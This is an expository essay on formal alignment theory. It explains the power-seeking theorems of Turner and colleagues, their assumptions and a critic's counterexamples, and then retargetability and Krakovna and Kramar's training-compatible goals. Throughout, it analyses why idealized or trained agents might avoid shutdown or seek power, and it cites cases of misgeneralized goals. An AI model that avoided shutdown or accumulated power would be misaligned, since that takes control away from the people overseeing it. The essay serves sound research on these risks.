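# Theorems about idealized agents and the behavior of trained neural networks

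## What a theorem about an agent can say about a trained network

Alignment theory is the part of AI safety research that uses definitions and proofs to study how artificial agents would behave and whether people could keep control of them. Many of its best-known theorems are about idealized agents, which are decision-makers defined mathematically, such as one that always takes the best available action. The AI systems that companies build are trained networks, which are neural networks whose behavior results from adjusting a very large number of numerical weights using data or reward. A theorem about an idealized agent applies to a trained network only if the network has the properties that the theorem assumes, and proving the theorem cannot show that the network has them.

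Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many environments where an agent can be switched off, most goals make it optimal for the agent to stay on. Suppose someone runs a language model on her company's servers, with access to email and the company's code, and wants to know whether it will interfere when she tries to stop it. To judge whether the theorem applies to her model, she needs to know what Turner and colleagues meant by an environment, a goal and an optimal choice, and how her model came to behave as it does.

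### States, actions and rewards

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the states that may come next. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that matters for the future. A reward function assigns numbers to what happens, and a policy specifies the action to take in each state.

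*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, uses a can-collecting robot as a small example. The robot's battery is either high or low. The robot can search the office for empty cans, wait for someone to bring it one or, when the battery is low, return to its base to recharge. Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery, and if the battery dies, somebody has to rescue the robot, for a reward of −3. The textbook leaves most of the other quantities as letters, so we can assume that searching brings in two cans per step on average and waiting brings in one. We can also assume that each search has an even chance of taking a high battery to low, or a low battery to dead, and that the rescuers recharge a dead battery.

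What should the robot do when its battery is low? That depends on how much later rewards count, which the discount rate fixes. The discount rate is a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward by it, so that the total is

$$R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

An optimal policy achieves the highest expected value of this sum from every state. With the numbers above, searching is never optimal when the battery is low. From that state, waiting forever has value $1/(1-\gamma)$. Recharging, and from then on searching when the battery is high and recharging when it is low, has value $2\gamma / \big((1-\gamma)(1+\gamma/2)\big)$. The second value is larger exactly when $\gamma$ exceeds 2/3, so a robot with a low battery should wait if $\gamma = 0.5$ and recharge if $\gamma = 0.9$, even though the reward function is the same. A large reward for standing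 still would change the optimal policy again.

Sutton and Barto call MDPs a "mathematically idealized" form of the learning problem. They also state openly, as the "reward hypothesis", their assumption that all goals amount to maximizing the expected sum of some numerical signal. Turner and colleagues use a simpler form of this idea, in which the reward function assigns a number to each state. They keep the MDP fixed, vary the reward function, and ask what the optimal policies tend to have in common.

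### How a language model gets its behavior

A language model is easy to describe in this vocabulary, except for the reward function. In *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model's probability distribution over next tokens. Each transition adds the chosen token to the text. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes text generation as an MDP and lists the reward as missing. Nothing in the production of text corresponds to winning a game, so developers have to construct a reward from data.

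The discount rate measures how far ahead the robot looks, but when applied over the tokens of a single answer, it sets how strongly training favors short answers. Developers often leave it at 1 in that setting, which does not mean that the model is patient about events in the world next year.

Training starts from a network with arbitrary weights. The developers choose a loss, which is a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on a batch of examples. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would reduce the loss fastest, and a program moves the weights a little way in that direction, over and over. This is gradient descent, and one step of it is

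$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step. In the first stage, pretraining, the examples come from an enormous collection of text, and the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists what developers have added after that: training to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences, "character training" to shape the model's personality and values, and reinforcement learning on math and coding problems whose answers a program can check.

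Reinforcement learning replaces examples to copy with trial and reward. The network produces an answer, a program or a second network scores it, and the update makes the tokens of a high-scoring answer more probable. Policy-gradient methods, a family that *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) covers, do this by adjusting the weights in the direction that raises the expected return, the sum of rewards. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, one step looks like this:

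$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, G \, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network gave to action $a$ in state $s$, and $G$ is the return that followed. The return multiplies the change to the weights. It is not normally among the network's inputs, and the formula does not copy the reward function into the network as a goal. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner, by then a critic of how people read his own theorems, suggested that "cognition-updater" would be a less misleading name for reward. In the theory of MDPs, a reward function represents the agent's goal, whereas in training, reward scales the weight updates. The definitions don't settle whether these updates ever give a network the goal that the reward function represents, which is a question about networks.

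The designers never write down the model's goal during this process, partly because nobody has a formula for being helpful. They choose texts, rankings and scoring programs, and then look at how the resulting model behaves. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares the process to growing something rather than building it (*The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026). Even when designers write an exact reward function, they have not written the model's goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. In new environments with plenty of keys, the agent collected the keys and ignored the chests, even though the reward was still for opening chests.

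### Validity, applicability and interpretation

The woman with the language model therefore has three questions to answer, and answering one does not settle the others. She needs to know whether the theorem's conclusion follows from its assumptions (validity), whether her model satisfies those assumptions (applicability), and whether the formal conclusion means what its English name suggests (interpretation).

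Validity is the easiest to settle, because a mathematician can read the proof, or someone can write it in a formal language and have a program such as Lean check every step. People who disagree about power-seeking also don't disagree about whether the proofs are valid. Thorstad, a philosopher who thinks the theorems give little support to fears of AI takeover, restates them at length and does not dispute the proofs.

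It is harder to show that the theorems apply to trained networks, as Turner and colleagues acknowledged. Their results cover optimal policies in finite MDPs. They wrote that most real tasks are only partially observable (the agent cannot see the whole state) and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They still expected their main conclusions to generalize, because researchers across the field are trying to bring learned policies closer to optimal. That expectation is reasonable, but it has not been proven for trained networks. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) raises two further limits. The power-seeking theorems assume a particular form of goal, a discounted sum of rewards collected step by step, and they assume a good deal about the situations in which the agent chooses.

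Two lines are enough to show how a valid theorem can have no bearing on a real system:

It is a theorem that a policy that is optimal for a reward of 1 in every running state and 0 in the "off" state never chooses to switch off. Nobody has shown that this language model's policy is optimal for that reward function, so the theorem doesn't establish that the model would never choose to switch off.

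The theorem is true for every discount rate $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1. Running forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, and a policy that switches off loses all reward from that point on. The proof would check in Lean. But the woman can't learn anything about her model from the theorem, because she has no reason to think her model is the kind of agent it describes.

She also should not conclude from a failed assumption that the network won't show the behavior. The failure removes one reason to expect the behavior, but the behavior may have another cause. Amodei, who doubts the theoretical argument for power-seeking, still worries that models might learn to rebel from the science fiction in their training text. A model that resisted shutdown for that reason would behave as the theorem's conclusion describes without satisfying its assumptions.

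Every policy is optimal for some reward function. If every state has the same reward, for example, then every policy is optimal, including one that switches itself off at once. So the example can't be repaired by assuming only that the model's policy is optimal for some reward function, rather than for that particular one. An assumption can support a prediction only if it excludes some behavior, and someone then has to show that the network meets it.

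The remaining difficulty is interpretation, because ordinary words have technical meanings here. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state, roughly, as how well an agent could do from that state on average over many different reward functions. The definition is sensible, but Thorstad observes that an agent might seek power in this sense in order to be in the best position to benefit humanity or save the whales. The claim that it would disempower people needs a separate argument. "Most goals" refers to a count of the ways to reassign the same reward values to different states, weighting each equally, though Turner and colleagues add in a footnote that some assignments may be likelier than others in practice. "Shutdown" means a state that the agent can never leave. A company that stops a language model usually keeps the weights and can start it again the same afternoon, so it is not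 obvious that an inescapable state accurately represents what the woman is about to do.

A theorem can be misinterpreted even after its proof has been carefully checked. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that a proof checker cannot catch errors in the specification, which consists of the theorem's statement and the definitions it rests on. Levine imagines a tool for proving inequalities that returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. The mathematician would probably notice the weaker inequality, but when a theorem uses a word like "power", a reader can take much longer to notice that it is about something else.

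### Three idealized agents and three views

Optimal policies are one of three families of idealized agent that matter for alignment theory. The second is expected-utility maximizers, which pick the option with the highest probability-weighted value under a single fixed utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any preferences over gambles that satisfy four axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility, and alignment theorists have often taken this as a reason to expect capable agents to look like maximizers. The third is reasoners with unlimited computation. The best known is AIXI, defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It plans by weighing every computable environment it might be in, and no physical machine could run it. The families overlap. Levine considers unlimited computation a serious drawback of the usual utility-maximizing picture too,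 because exact updating and a search through every possible future require far more computation than any real system has.

Researchers disagree about how much these theorems bear on trained networks, and they hold three views. One is that the theorems extend to trained agents. Unlike the original theorems, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) takes training into account. It assumes that training leaves the agent with a goal chosen at random from all those that fit its behavior so far, and proves that, under further conditions, most such goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown in a new situation. In what seems a fair assessment, *The Veto Variable* (2026) says that this result still relies on an idealization, but assumes the agent's goal is compatible with training instead of assuming the agent is optimal. Krakovna and Kramar list their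 assumptions and ask for work on how likely each is to hold.

On the opposing view, the theorems mislead people about trained networks. Turner's 2022 essay treats any reasoning that starts from the premise that trained agents maximize reward as suspect until someone supports it in another way. Amodei objects to the argument for inevitable power-seeking more broadly. In his opinion it hides many assumptions, and one of the most important is that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow, coherent goal. He reports that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more complicated than that. (He also sells the models in question, though the observation can be checked without trusting him.)

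The third view is that the main difficulty may soon be showing that a real network satisfies a theorem's assumptions. AI systems now find proofs that a program can verify, so theorists may soon be able to prove new theorems about idealized agents with little effort. Someone who holds this view would ask the woman what she can measure about her own model before proving anything more about optimal policies.

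## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues based their theorems on counting the outcomes available to an agent. If an agent has one way to shut down and many ways to stay on, more goals favor staying on. The 2019 version of the paper applied this idea only to goals in which each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. The version presented at NeurIPS in 2021 extended it to any reward function. Most of the difficulty lies in specifying exactly which environments the counting argument works in.

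### A fork with one way to shut down

Suppose an agent starts in a state where it can shut down or carry on. If it shuts down, it stays off forever. If it carries on, it reaches a junction, where it chooses outcome A or B and stays there forever. Suppose also that the agent is completely patient, meaning it maximizes its average reward over an endless future. The rewards at the start and the junction then don't affect its choices, because it spends only one step in each.

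Now give the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to the three lasting outcomes in every possible order:

| Off | A | B | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | carry on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | carry on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | carry on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | carry on |

Shutdown is best in two of the six possible rankings of shutdown, A and B. A and B are also best in two each, and the agent has to keep running to reach either one. Keeping running is therefore best in four of the six rankings, even though nobody gave the agent a wish to survive.

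With $k$ other lasting outcomes instead of two, the off state has the highest reward in $k!$ of the $(k+1)!$ orders, which is one in $k+1$. With nine alternatives, the fraction is a tenth. It is the same for any set of distinct reward values. If we permute rewards over all five states of the original fork, as Turner and colleagues would, the off state still has a higher reward than both A and B in a third of the 120 permutations.

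### Visit distributions and POWER

Turner and colleagues make "options" precise with visit distributions. A visit distribution records how often a policy visits each state, with a visit after $t$ steps weighted by $\gamma^t$. In the fork, the policy that shuts down has weight 1 on the start and $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ on the off state. The policy that heads for A has weight 1 on the start, $\gamma$ on the junction and $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$ on A. A policy's discounted return is the sum of each state's weight times its reward.

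The set of all visit distributions available from a state therefore contains everything about the environment that could matter to an agent whose rewards depend only on states. Some of these distributions never matter. For example, if an agent can settle in either of two states, alternating between them forever is never strictly better than settling in the better one. Turner and colleagues call such distributions dominated, and several of their results exclude them.

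Their measure of a state's power is

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most discounted reward that an agent with reward function $R$ can expect to collect from state $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next. $\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}$ averages over reward functions drawn from a distribution $\mathcal D$, which represents the range of goals. The weights on the remaining steps sum to $\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step and keeps it bounded as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

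Turner and colleagues calculate the POWER of several example states when rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A terminal state, which the agent can never leave, has a POWER of 1/2, the expected value of a single draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move next door and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two draws. In a third state, the agent can stay or keep moving to a neighbor and back, but it can't stay in the neighbor. The POWER of this state is between the other two, at $(2/3+\gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$, or about 0.59 when $\gamma=0.9$.

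The junction in the fork also has a POWER of 2/3. With $k$ lasting outcomes to choose from, its POWER would be $k/(k+1)$, so extra outcomes soon add little. A second outcome adds 1/6, and an eleventh adds less than 1/100.

These POWER values depend on the distribution $\mathcal D$. If $\mathcal D$ puts all its probability on the reward function that gives 1 for being off and 0 for everything else, the off state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues point this out, and use the permutation count to explain in what sense the off state could still have less.

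### Copies and the swapping argument

One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of certain pairs of states makes every visit distribution in the smaller set exactly equal to one in the larger set.

For a patient agent, only the long-run fraction of time spent in each state matters. Turner and colleagues call a list of these fractions a recurrent state distribution. Shutting down allows one distribution, with all the time spent off. Carrying on allows two, with all the time spent in A or all of it in B. Swapping the labels "off" and "A" turns the single outcome of shutting down into one of the outcomes of carrying on, so the larger set contains a copy of the smaller.

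Take any reward function $R$ that makes shutting down strictly better, and let $\phi R$ be the same rewards after the swap. Write $V_{\text{on}}$ and $V_{\text{off}}$ for the best values obtainable by carrying on and by shutting down. Then

$$V_{\text{on}}(\phi R)\;\ge\;V_{\text{off}}(R)\;>\;V_{\text{on}}(R)\;\ge\;V_{\text{off}}(\phi R).$$

The first step holds because the copy of shutting down offers under $\phi R$ whatever shutting down offered under $R$. The middle step is the supposition about $R$. The last step holds because making the same swap twice undoes it, so an agent that carried on under $R$ could already get whatever shutting down offers under $\phi R$. The preference under $R$ is therefore reversed under $\phi R$.

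Different reward functions also stay different after the swap, so each permutation that favors shutdown has its own partner that favors carrying on. The permutations that favor shutdown therefore can't outnumber those that favor carrying on. In the table above, the two orders that favor shutdown pair with the two that give A the reward of 3. The two orders that give B the reward of 3 are left over, so four of the six orders favor carrying on.

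### What "most" means, and the results

Thorstad calls this setup the Orbital Markov Model, after the orbit of a reward function, which is the set of all its permutations. When Turner and colleagues write that one quantity is at least as large as another for most reward functions, they mean that in every orbit, at least as many permutations make the first quantity strictly larger as make it strictly smaller. Permutations that make the two quantities equal don't count toward either total.

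An even split satisfies this definition, so it is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most". Turner and colleagues therefore add to each main result that the reverse statement is false when the larger set has a suitable option left over after the copying. Read literally, this second clause guarantees a strict majority in at least one orbit. It can't guarantee one in every orbit, because a reward function that gives every state the same reward always produces a tie. The theorems also don't give the size of the majority. The two-thirds in the fork came from counting directly. Turner and colleagues leave open whether an environment with a million suitable swaps has stronger incentives than an environment with one.

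The theorems apply to probability distributions over reward functions, which include a single known reward function as a special case. If a distribution draws each state's reward independently and identically, permuting the states doesn't change it, so its orbit has one member and the inequality holds for that distribution.

| Result | Discount rate | What the environment must contain | Conclusion, for "most" |
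|---|---|---|---|
| More options, more POWER | any $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 | The options from one state contain a copy of another state's undominated options | The first state has at least as much POWER |
| Keeping options open | any $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 | The options after action $a$ contain a copy of the options after action $a'$, with a condition on returning (for POWER) and one on third actions (for optimality) | $a$ leads to at least as much POWER, and is at least as likely to be optimal |
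| Long-run outcomes and POWER | $\gamma=1$ | The long-run outcomes from one state contain a copy of another state's undominated ones | The first state has at least as much POWER |
| Larger sets of outcomes | average reward | One set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and no other undominated outcome shares a state with either | An optimal agent is at least as likely to end up in the larger set |
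| Avoiding any one resting place | average reward | The agent can settle for good in a given state and also in some other state | An optimal agent is at least as likely to end up elsewhere as in the given state |

The condition on returning is that $a'$ does not lead back to the state where the agent chose it. The condition on third actions is that no other kind of action available there leads to the same states.

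The shutdown result comes from the last row. A robot could idle in one spot of a room indefinitely, but for most reward functions it won't settle in that particular spot, though it may pass through. An agent can't pass through the off state, so one that ends up elsewhere never entered it. For most reward functions, the policies with the highest average reward therefore avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man by keeping the game's rules but varying the reward function instead of using the game's score. Most reward functions favor not running into the ghost, although few of them resemble the real score.

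### The discount rate

The result for the fork depends on the agent being patient. The rewards 100, 99, 97, 93 and 0 can be assigned to the five states in 120 ways. With $\gamma=1/2$, and leaving out the start state's reward, which both routes share, shutting down is worth the off state's reward. Carrying on is worth the average of the junction's reward and the higher of the rewards at A and B. Shutting down is worth more in 70 of the 120 assignments. The second-best state is nearly as good as the best and one state is terrible, so a single middling reward is usually greater than the average of a higher one and a lower one. Once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.99, shutting down is worth more in only 40 assignments, the same number as for the patient agent. This threshold varies with the reward function.

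This doesn't contradict the results that hold at every discount rate, because the fork doesn't meet their condition. Shutting down puts a weight of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ on a single state one step away. No policy that carries on does that, so the options for carrying on don't include a copy of shutting down. If shutting down also took the agent through an intermediate state, the two routes would match step for step. The copy would then exist at every $\gamma$, and carrying on would always be optimal for most reward functions.

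Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with the discount rate $\gamma$. An action that strictly seeks POWER at $\gamma=1$ therefore also does so when the agent is nearly but not completely patient, with $\gamma$ close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave the corresponding result for optimality to future work, so the shutdown theorem is about agents that maximize average reward.

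### The assumptions

The results require a finite MDP, a fully observed state, an optimal policy and rewards that depend only on the state. Those about POWER also require bounded rewards. The environment must contain the exact copy that each result requires.

Which of two states has more POWER can depend on whether the agent is optimal. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can go to one of two states. From the first it can easily reach two lasting outcomes. From the second it can reach three, but reaching two of those requires finding, for each, the one correct action among $10^{10^{10}}$. If rewards are uniformly random and the agent is patient, the formula gives the second state a POWER of 3/4 and the first 2/3. An agent that will never find the rare actions can reach only one outcome from the second state, so for that agent the second state's value is only 1/2,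 less than the first's. Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER for such limited agents but prove their theorems for optimal ones. Turner and Tadepalli later replaced optimality with a weaker property, retargetability.

The assumption about rewards makes the count depend on what is included in a state. Suppose the environment logs the agent's button presses and records one more press after shutdown, although that press has no effect. If there are two buttons, there are now two lasting off states, and shutdown is best in half of all the orders instead of a third. A critic made the general point in comments under Turner's posts about the work. If a complete log of actions is added to an environment, its states form a tree that branches equally everywhere, so every state has the same POWER under independent random rewards.

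Turner agreed that the tendency disappears for most reward functions on the enlarged set of states. He replied that such a log is unnatural, because it keeps recording the choices of an agent that can no longer affect anything else, and that the goals people might give an agent are far more structured than random functions of a log. Both replies are reasonable, but the second relies on a judgment about which goals are likely, and the permutation count contains no such judgment.

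### The dispute over scope

The theorems rest on about twenty definitions. The same critic, who had spent more than forty hours on successive versions of the paper, argued that readers couldn't tell which environments the theorems covered and that informal summaries made them look more general than they were. Nobody in these exchanges found an error in a proof. Turner later came to object to how people used the results, but in 2023 he still called his earlier post about them, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, "correct in its narrow technical claims".

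Turner conceded that the paper needed a plainer description of where it applied and gave one for agents that maximize average reward. It covers a choice between two actions whose long-run outcomes don't overlap, where one action's set of outcomes contains a copy of the other's. The critic's counterexample has five states in a row. In each of the first four the agent can stay or move on, and the fifth is shutdown. For a patient agent with uniformly random rewards, POWER falls along the row from 5/6 to 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2. Yet the best state lies beyond the first in four cases out of five, so most goals favor moving on from the first state even though doing so lowers POWER.

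Turner answered that the street is not a fork of the required kind, because the outcomes open after moving on are also open after staying. He added that the theory correctly predicts that most goals won't take the agent to the last state. The theorem statements support both points, but the critic was right that the paper's summary contained no warning about such cases. An appendix contains a similar case, in which one action leads to more POWER than the alternative (3/4 versus 2/3) but is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. This can happen because POWER averages how well the agent can do, while optimality depends only on which action does better. "Optimal policies tend to seek power" is therefore not true of all finite MDPs.

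The theorems can apply in states where the agent has a reversible action, though the critic claimed they never do. The result about keeping options open requires only that the agent can't return after taking the action that leaves it fewer options. In the fork with equal delays, the result would still apply if the agent could walk back from the junction to the start, because shutting down would remain irreversible. The critic's objection does hold for most everyday moves. If an agent can step left or right and then step back, both moves leave the same long-run outcomes open, so the theorems about average reward can't distinguish between them.

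The critic also warned that the theorems may not apply where the agent can go around in cycles. The shutdown result requires a state other than "off" in which the agent can stay permanently. Suppose instead that the agent must alternate forever between two states unless it shuts down. No relabeling turns "always off" into "half the time here and half the time there", so the agent's other options include no copy of shutdown. If the three rewards are 100, 99 and 0, shutdown is best in four of the six ways to assign them to the states. This gap is more serious than it looks, because a working server changes state all the time and, if the description of its state includes a running clock, never settles until someone stops it.

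The longest argument was about randomness. Turner and colleagues write that their theorems apply to stochastic environments, and none of the theorems assumes a deterministic one. But a copy has to reproduce every probability exactly, which the critic argued almost never happens. For instance, if one ghost in Pac-Man moves at random, the player can't be sure of reaching any particular final screen, and the shutdown result no longer applies.

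If the patient agent in the fork reaches the outcome it aims for 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time, while shutdown remains certain, the copy no longer exists. With the rewards 100, 99, 97, 93 and 0, shutdown is then best in 64 of the 120 permutations, so the claim about most permutations is false for that reward function.

Turner replied that environments with almost the right symmetry should almost obey the theorems, and he sketched a reason for the case of uniformly random rewards. He is right about that case in the fork, where carrying on is best with a probability of about 0.63, compared with 0.67 when the agent never slips. His sketch doesn't extend to the stronger claim that the 2021 version added to the 2019 one, which concerns permutations of an arbitrary reward function. The paper acknowledges that irregular randomness makes the similarity requirement hard to satisfy,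 and lists "almost similar" sets of outcomes as future work.

Turner and colleagues also suggest that in a room with a vase, optimal policies tend not to break it immediately, because an agent can break an intact vase later but can't restore a broken one. The critic replied that many reward functions ignore the vase, and that swapping "intact" with "broken" turns any goal that favors preserving it into one that favors breaking it. Turner clarified that he meant only the immediate choice. Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of "most". Reward functions that ignore the vase count for neither side, and an even split among the rest is enough to satisfy the definition. Readers will probably take the claim that optimal policies "tend to avoid" breaking vases to mean something stronger.

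### Where proof gives way to conjecture

Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their theorems to conjecture that when $\gamma$ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. An early draft presented resource acquisition as a consequence of a theorem, but in the 2021 version it is only a conjecture.

The proofs could not have established this conjecture, because their environments contain only states and transitions, with no separate representation of resources and no second agent whose options could shrink. In the fork, carrying on gives the agent a choice between A and B, and the theorem still holds if everyone else does well in both. Proving the conjecture would require modeling the other agents and showing that they lose what this agent gains. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand if,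 when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

Turner and colleagues are similarly careful about goals that people choose on purpose. They argue that, without other information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favor seeking power wherever their conditions hold. But the fact that designers usually try to specify a good reward function is relevant information. Turner and colleagues reply only that it may be hard to find the permutations that don't reward harmful power-seeking. No theorem in the paper establishes how hard it is.

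## The case that the results extend to trained agents

No trained network is an optimal policy, so the 2021 theorems don't apply directly to any real system. Some researchers still expect them to hold in some form for trained agents. They point out that the counting argument works for many agents that are far from optimal, and that theorists can add the effects of training on an agent's goals to their models.

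### Retargetable decisions

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) reduce the game Pac-Man to three final outcomes. Pac-Man can die to a nearby ghost, or survive and finish with a cherry or an apple. The outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. As in the fork, an agent that always picks the best outcome survives in four of the six orders.

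A satisficer doesn't look for the best outcome. It picks at random among those that are good enough, which here means a utility of at least 3. When death has a utility of 0, the satisficer never picks it. When death has a utility of 10 or 5, death and one of the fruits are both good enough, so the satisficer dies half the time. Two orders therefore favor survival, four are ties and none favors death. (Turner and Tadepalli's caption gives two-thirds as the share of orders that favor survival, but their own numbers give one-third.)

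A Boltzmann-rational agent picks an outcome of utility $u$ with probability proportional to $e^{u/T}$, so a higher temperature $T$ makes its choices more random. At $T = 1$, it nearly always picks the best outcome. At $T = 20$, it picks death only 42% of the time even when death has the highest utility, so survival is more likely however the outcomes are ranked.

| How the agent picks | Survival likelier | Tie | Death likelier |
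|---|---|---|---|
| The best outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| The worst outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Any outcome worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Noisily, temperature 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Noisily, temperature 20 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

These agents have little in common except that their choices depend only on the outcomes' utilities. Death has each of the three utilities in two of the six orders, so whatever probabilities an agent gives to the outcomes worth 10, 5 and 0, its average probability of dying is one-third. Its average probability of surviving is two-thirds because it survives in two of the three outcomes. Even an agent that always chooses the outcome with the lowest utility survives in four of the six orders.

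Turner and Tadepalli call the general property retargetability. Write $f(A\mid\theta)$ for the probability that a decision procedure picks something from the set $A$ when its parameter is $\theta$. The parameter can be a utility function, a reward function or any other setting that someone could permute. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if some permutation $\phi$ reverses every preference for $A$:

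$$f(A\mid\theta)>f(B\mid\theta)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(A\mid\phi\theta)<f(B\mid\phi\theta).$$

Often several permutations do this. In the Pac-Man example, we can swap death's utility with the cherry's or with the apple's. Suppose $n$ permutations each reverse every preference for $A$, keep parameters within the set under consideration, and never produce the same parameter as one another. Each parameter that favors $A$ then has $n$ partners that favor $B$, and no two parameters share a partner, so in every orbit at least $n$ times as many parameters favor $B$ as favor $A$.

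This settles whether more copies of the smaller set give a stronger tendency, a question Turner and colleagues left open in 2021. If the larger set contains 500 suitable copies, at least 500 times as many permutations favor it as favor the smaller set. Ties still don't count, so the satisficer meets the condition, with two orders favoring the larger set and none favoring the smaller.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that the result holds for any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. The proof still requires one set of options to contain exact copies of the other, so a ghost that moves at random remains a problem. The agent must also choose among outcomes, not individual button presses, since a Pac-Man player that presses buttons at random will probably die early. In a footnote, they compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen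 destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

Some procedures aren't retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of an agent that always picks death, whatever its parameter. A more practical example is a system that copies what people do. Nobody can redirect it by permuting a utility function, because it doesn't take one as input.

### An agent that learns by exploring

The same definition can apply to a whole training process. The parameter is then the reward function used in training, and $f$ is the probability that training produces a policy that ends up in a given set of outcomes. The main attraction of this approach for neural networks is that it doesn't require the trained network to contain a goal or maximize reward, only that a change in the reward function would have changed what the network learned to do.

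Turner and Tadepalli work this out for a simple learner that has five actions, each with a fixed reward, and 100 trials to find the best one. On each trial it explores with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the action that has looked best so far. After the last trial it settles on the action with the highest estimated reward. The probability that it never tried the best action is at most $(1-\epsilon/4)^{100}$, or about 0.6% when $\epsilon=0.2$. So if it learns to take the first action, that action almost certainly had the highest reward, and swapping that reward with any of the other four would have made it learn something else. At least four times as many permutations of the rewards lead it to one of the other four actions as to the first.

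Their larger example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. They ask whether training produces agents that leave the first room, where the only item is a key. Suppose the agent receives a fixed reward at the end for each kind of item it holds. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, never picks up the key, so no choice of rewards for the items could make it leave, which means it is not retargetable away from the first room. An algorithm that can explore the next three rooms will also find a sword. If it still learns to stay in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping their values would make it leave.

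The argument about the three extra rooms is informal, and Turner and Tadepalli call their inferences from it speculative. They expect better training algorithms to be more retargetable, because a good algorithm can train an agent for many different tasks. On this account, the reinforcement learning agents of 2022 didn't resist shutdown because they couldn't learn such complicated behavior. The tendency to resist should then grow as training improves. This prediction could turn out to be wrong, and researchers could test part of it in a simulator by permuting the rewards, training again and checking whether the behavior changes to match.

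Even a competent learner can fail to be retargetable if some outcomes are much harder to find than others. Suppose an agent has a trillion actions and only two of them lead to a certain outcome. After a hundred trials it will almost certainly not have found that outcome, so moving the reward there, however large, won't affect what it learns.

Like the 2021 count, Turner and Tadepalli's count gives every permutation of the reward function equal weight. A company that trained its model to be helpful could reasonably reply that most of the counted reward functions have nothing to do with its model. The company needs to know how much its training has left undecided.

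### Goals that fit the training

To study whether the results extend to trained agents, Krakovna and Kramar divide the states of an agent's environment into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the trained agent's action in each visited state is the best one available.

The set of goals consistent with an agent's behavior in training usually includes some that the designers did not intend. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behavior in training was consistent with both a goal of reaching the coin and a goal of reaching the end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

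Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function, and that training picks this goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible set. They place the agent in a new state, from which it can't reach any state it visited in training. One of the available actions is certain to shut it down, and the shutdown state is also new. They also assume finitely many states and actions, no negative rewards and a high enough discount rate.

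Suppose a company trains a delivery robot in a building where it can go from the hall to the depot or the canteen. The episode ends at either place, and the robot learns to go to the depot. A reward of 80 for the depot and 20 for the canteen fits this behavior. The company then moves the robot to a second building, where it can shut down, go to the workshop, or go to the garage. It can stay in the workshop or the garage indefinitely.

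There are six ways to assign rewards of 100, 5 and 1 to the three new places. The depot is still worth more than the canteen in all six, so a robot with any of these goals would have behaved the same way in the first building. This is why Krakovna and Kramar can permute the rewards of unseen states without contradicting anything that happened in training.

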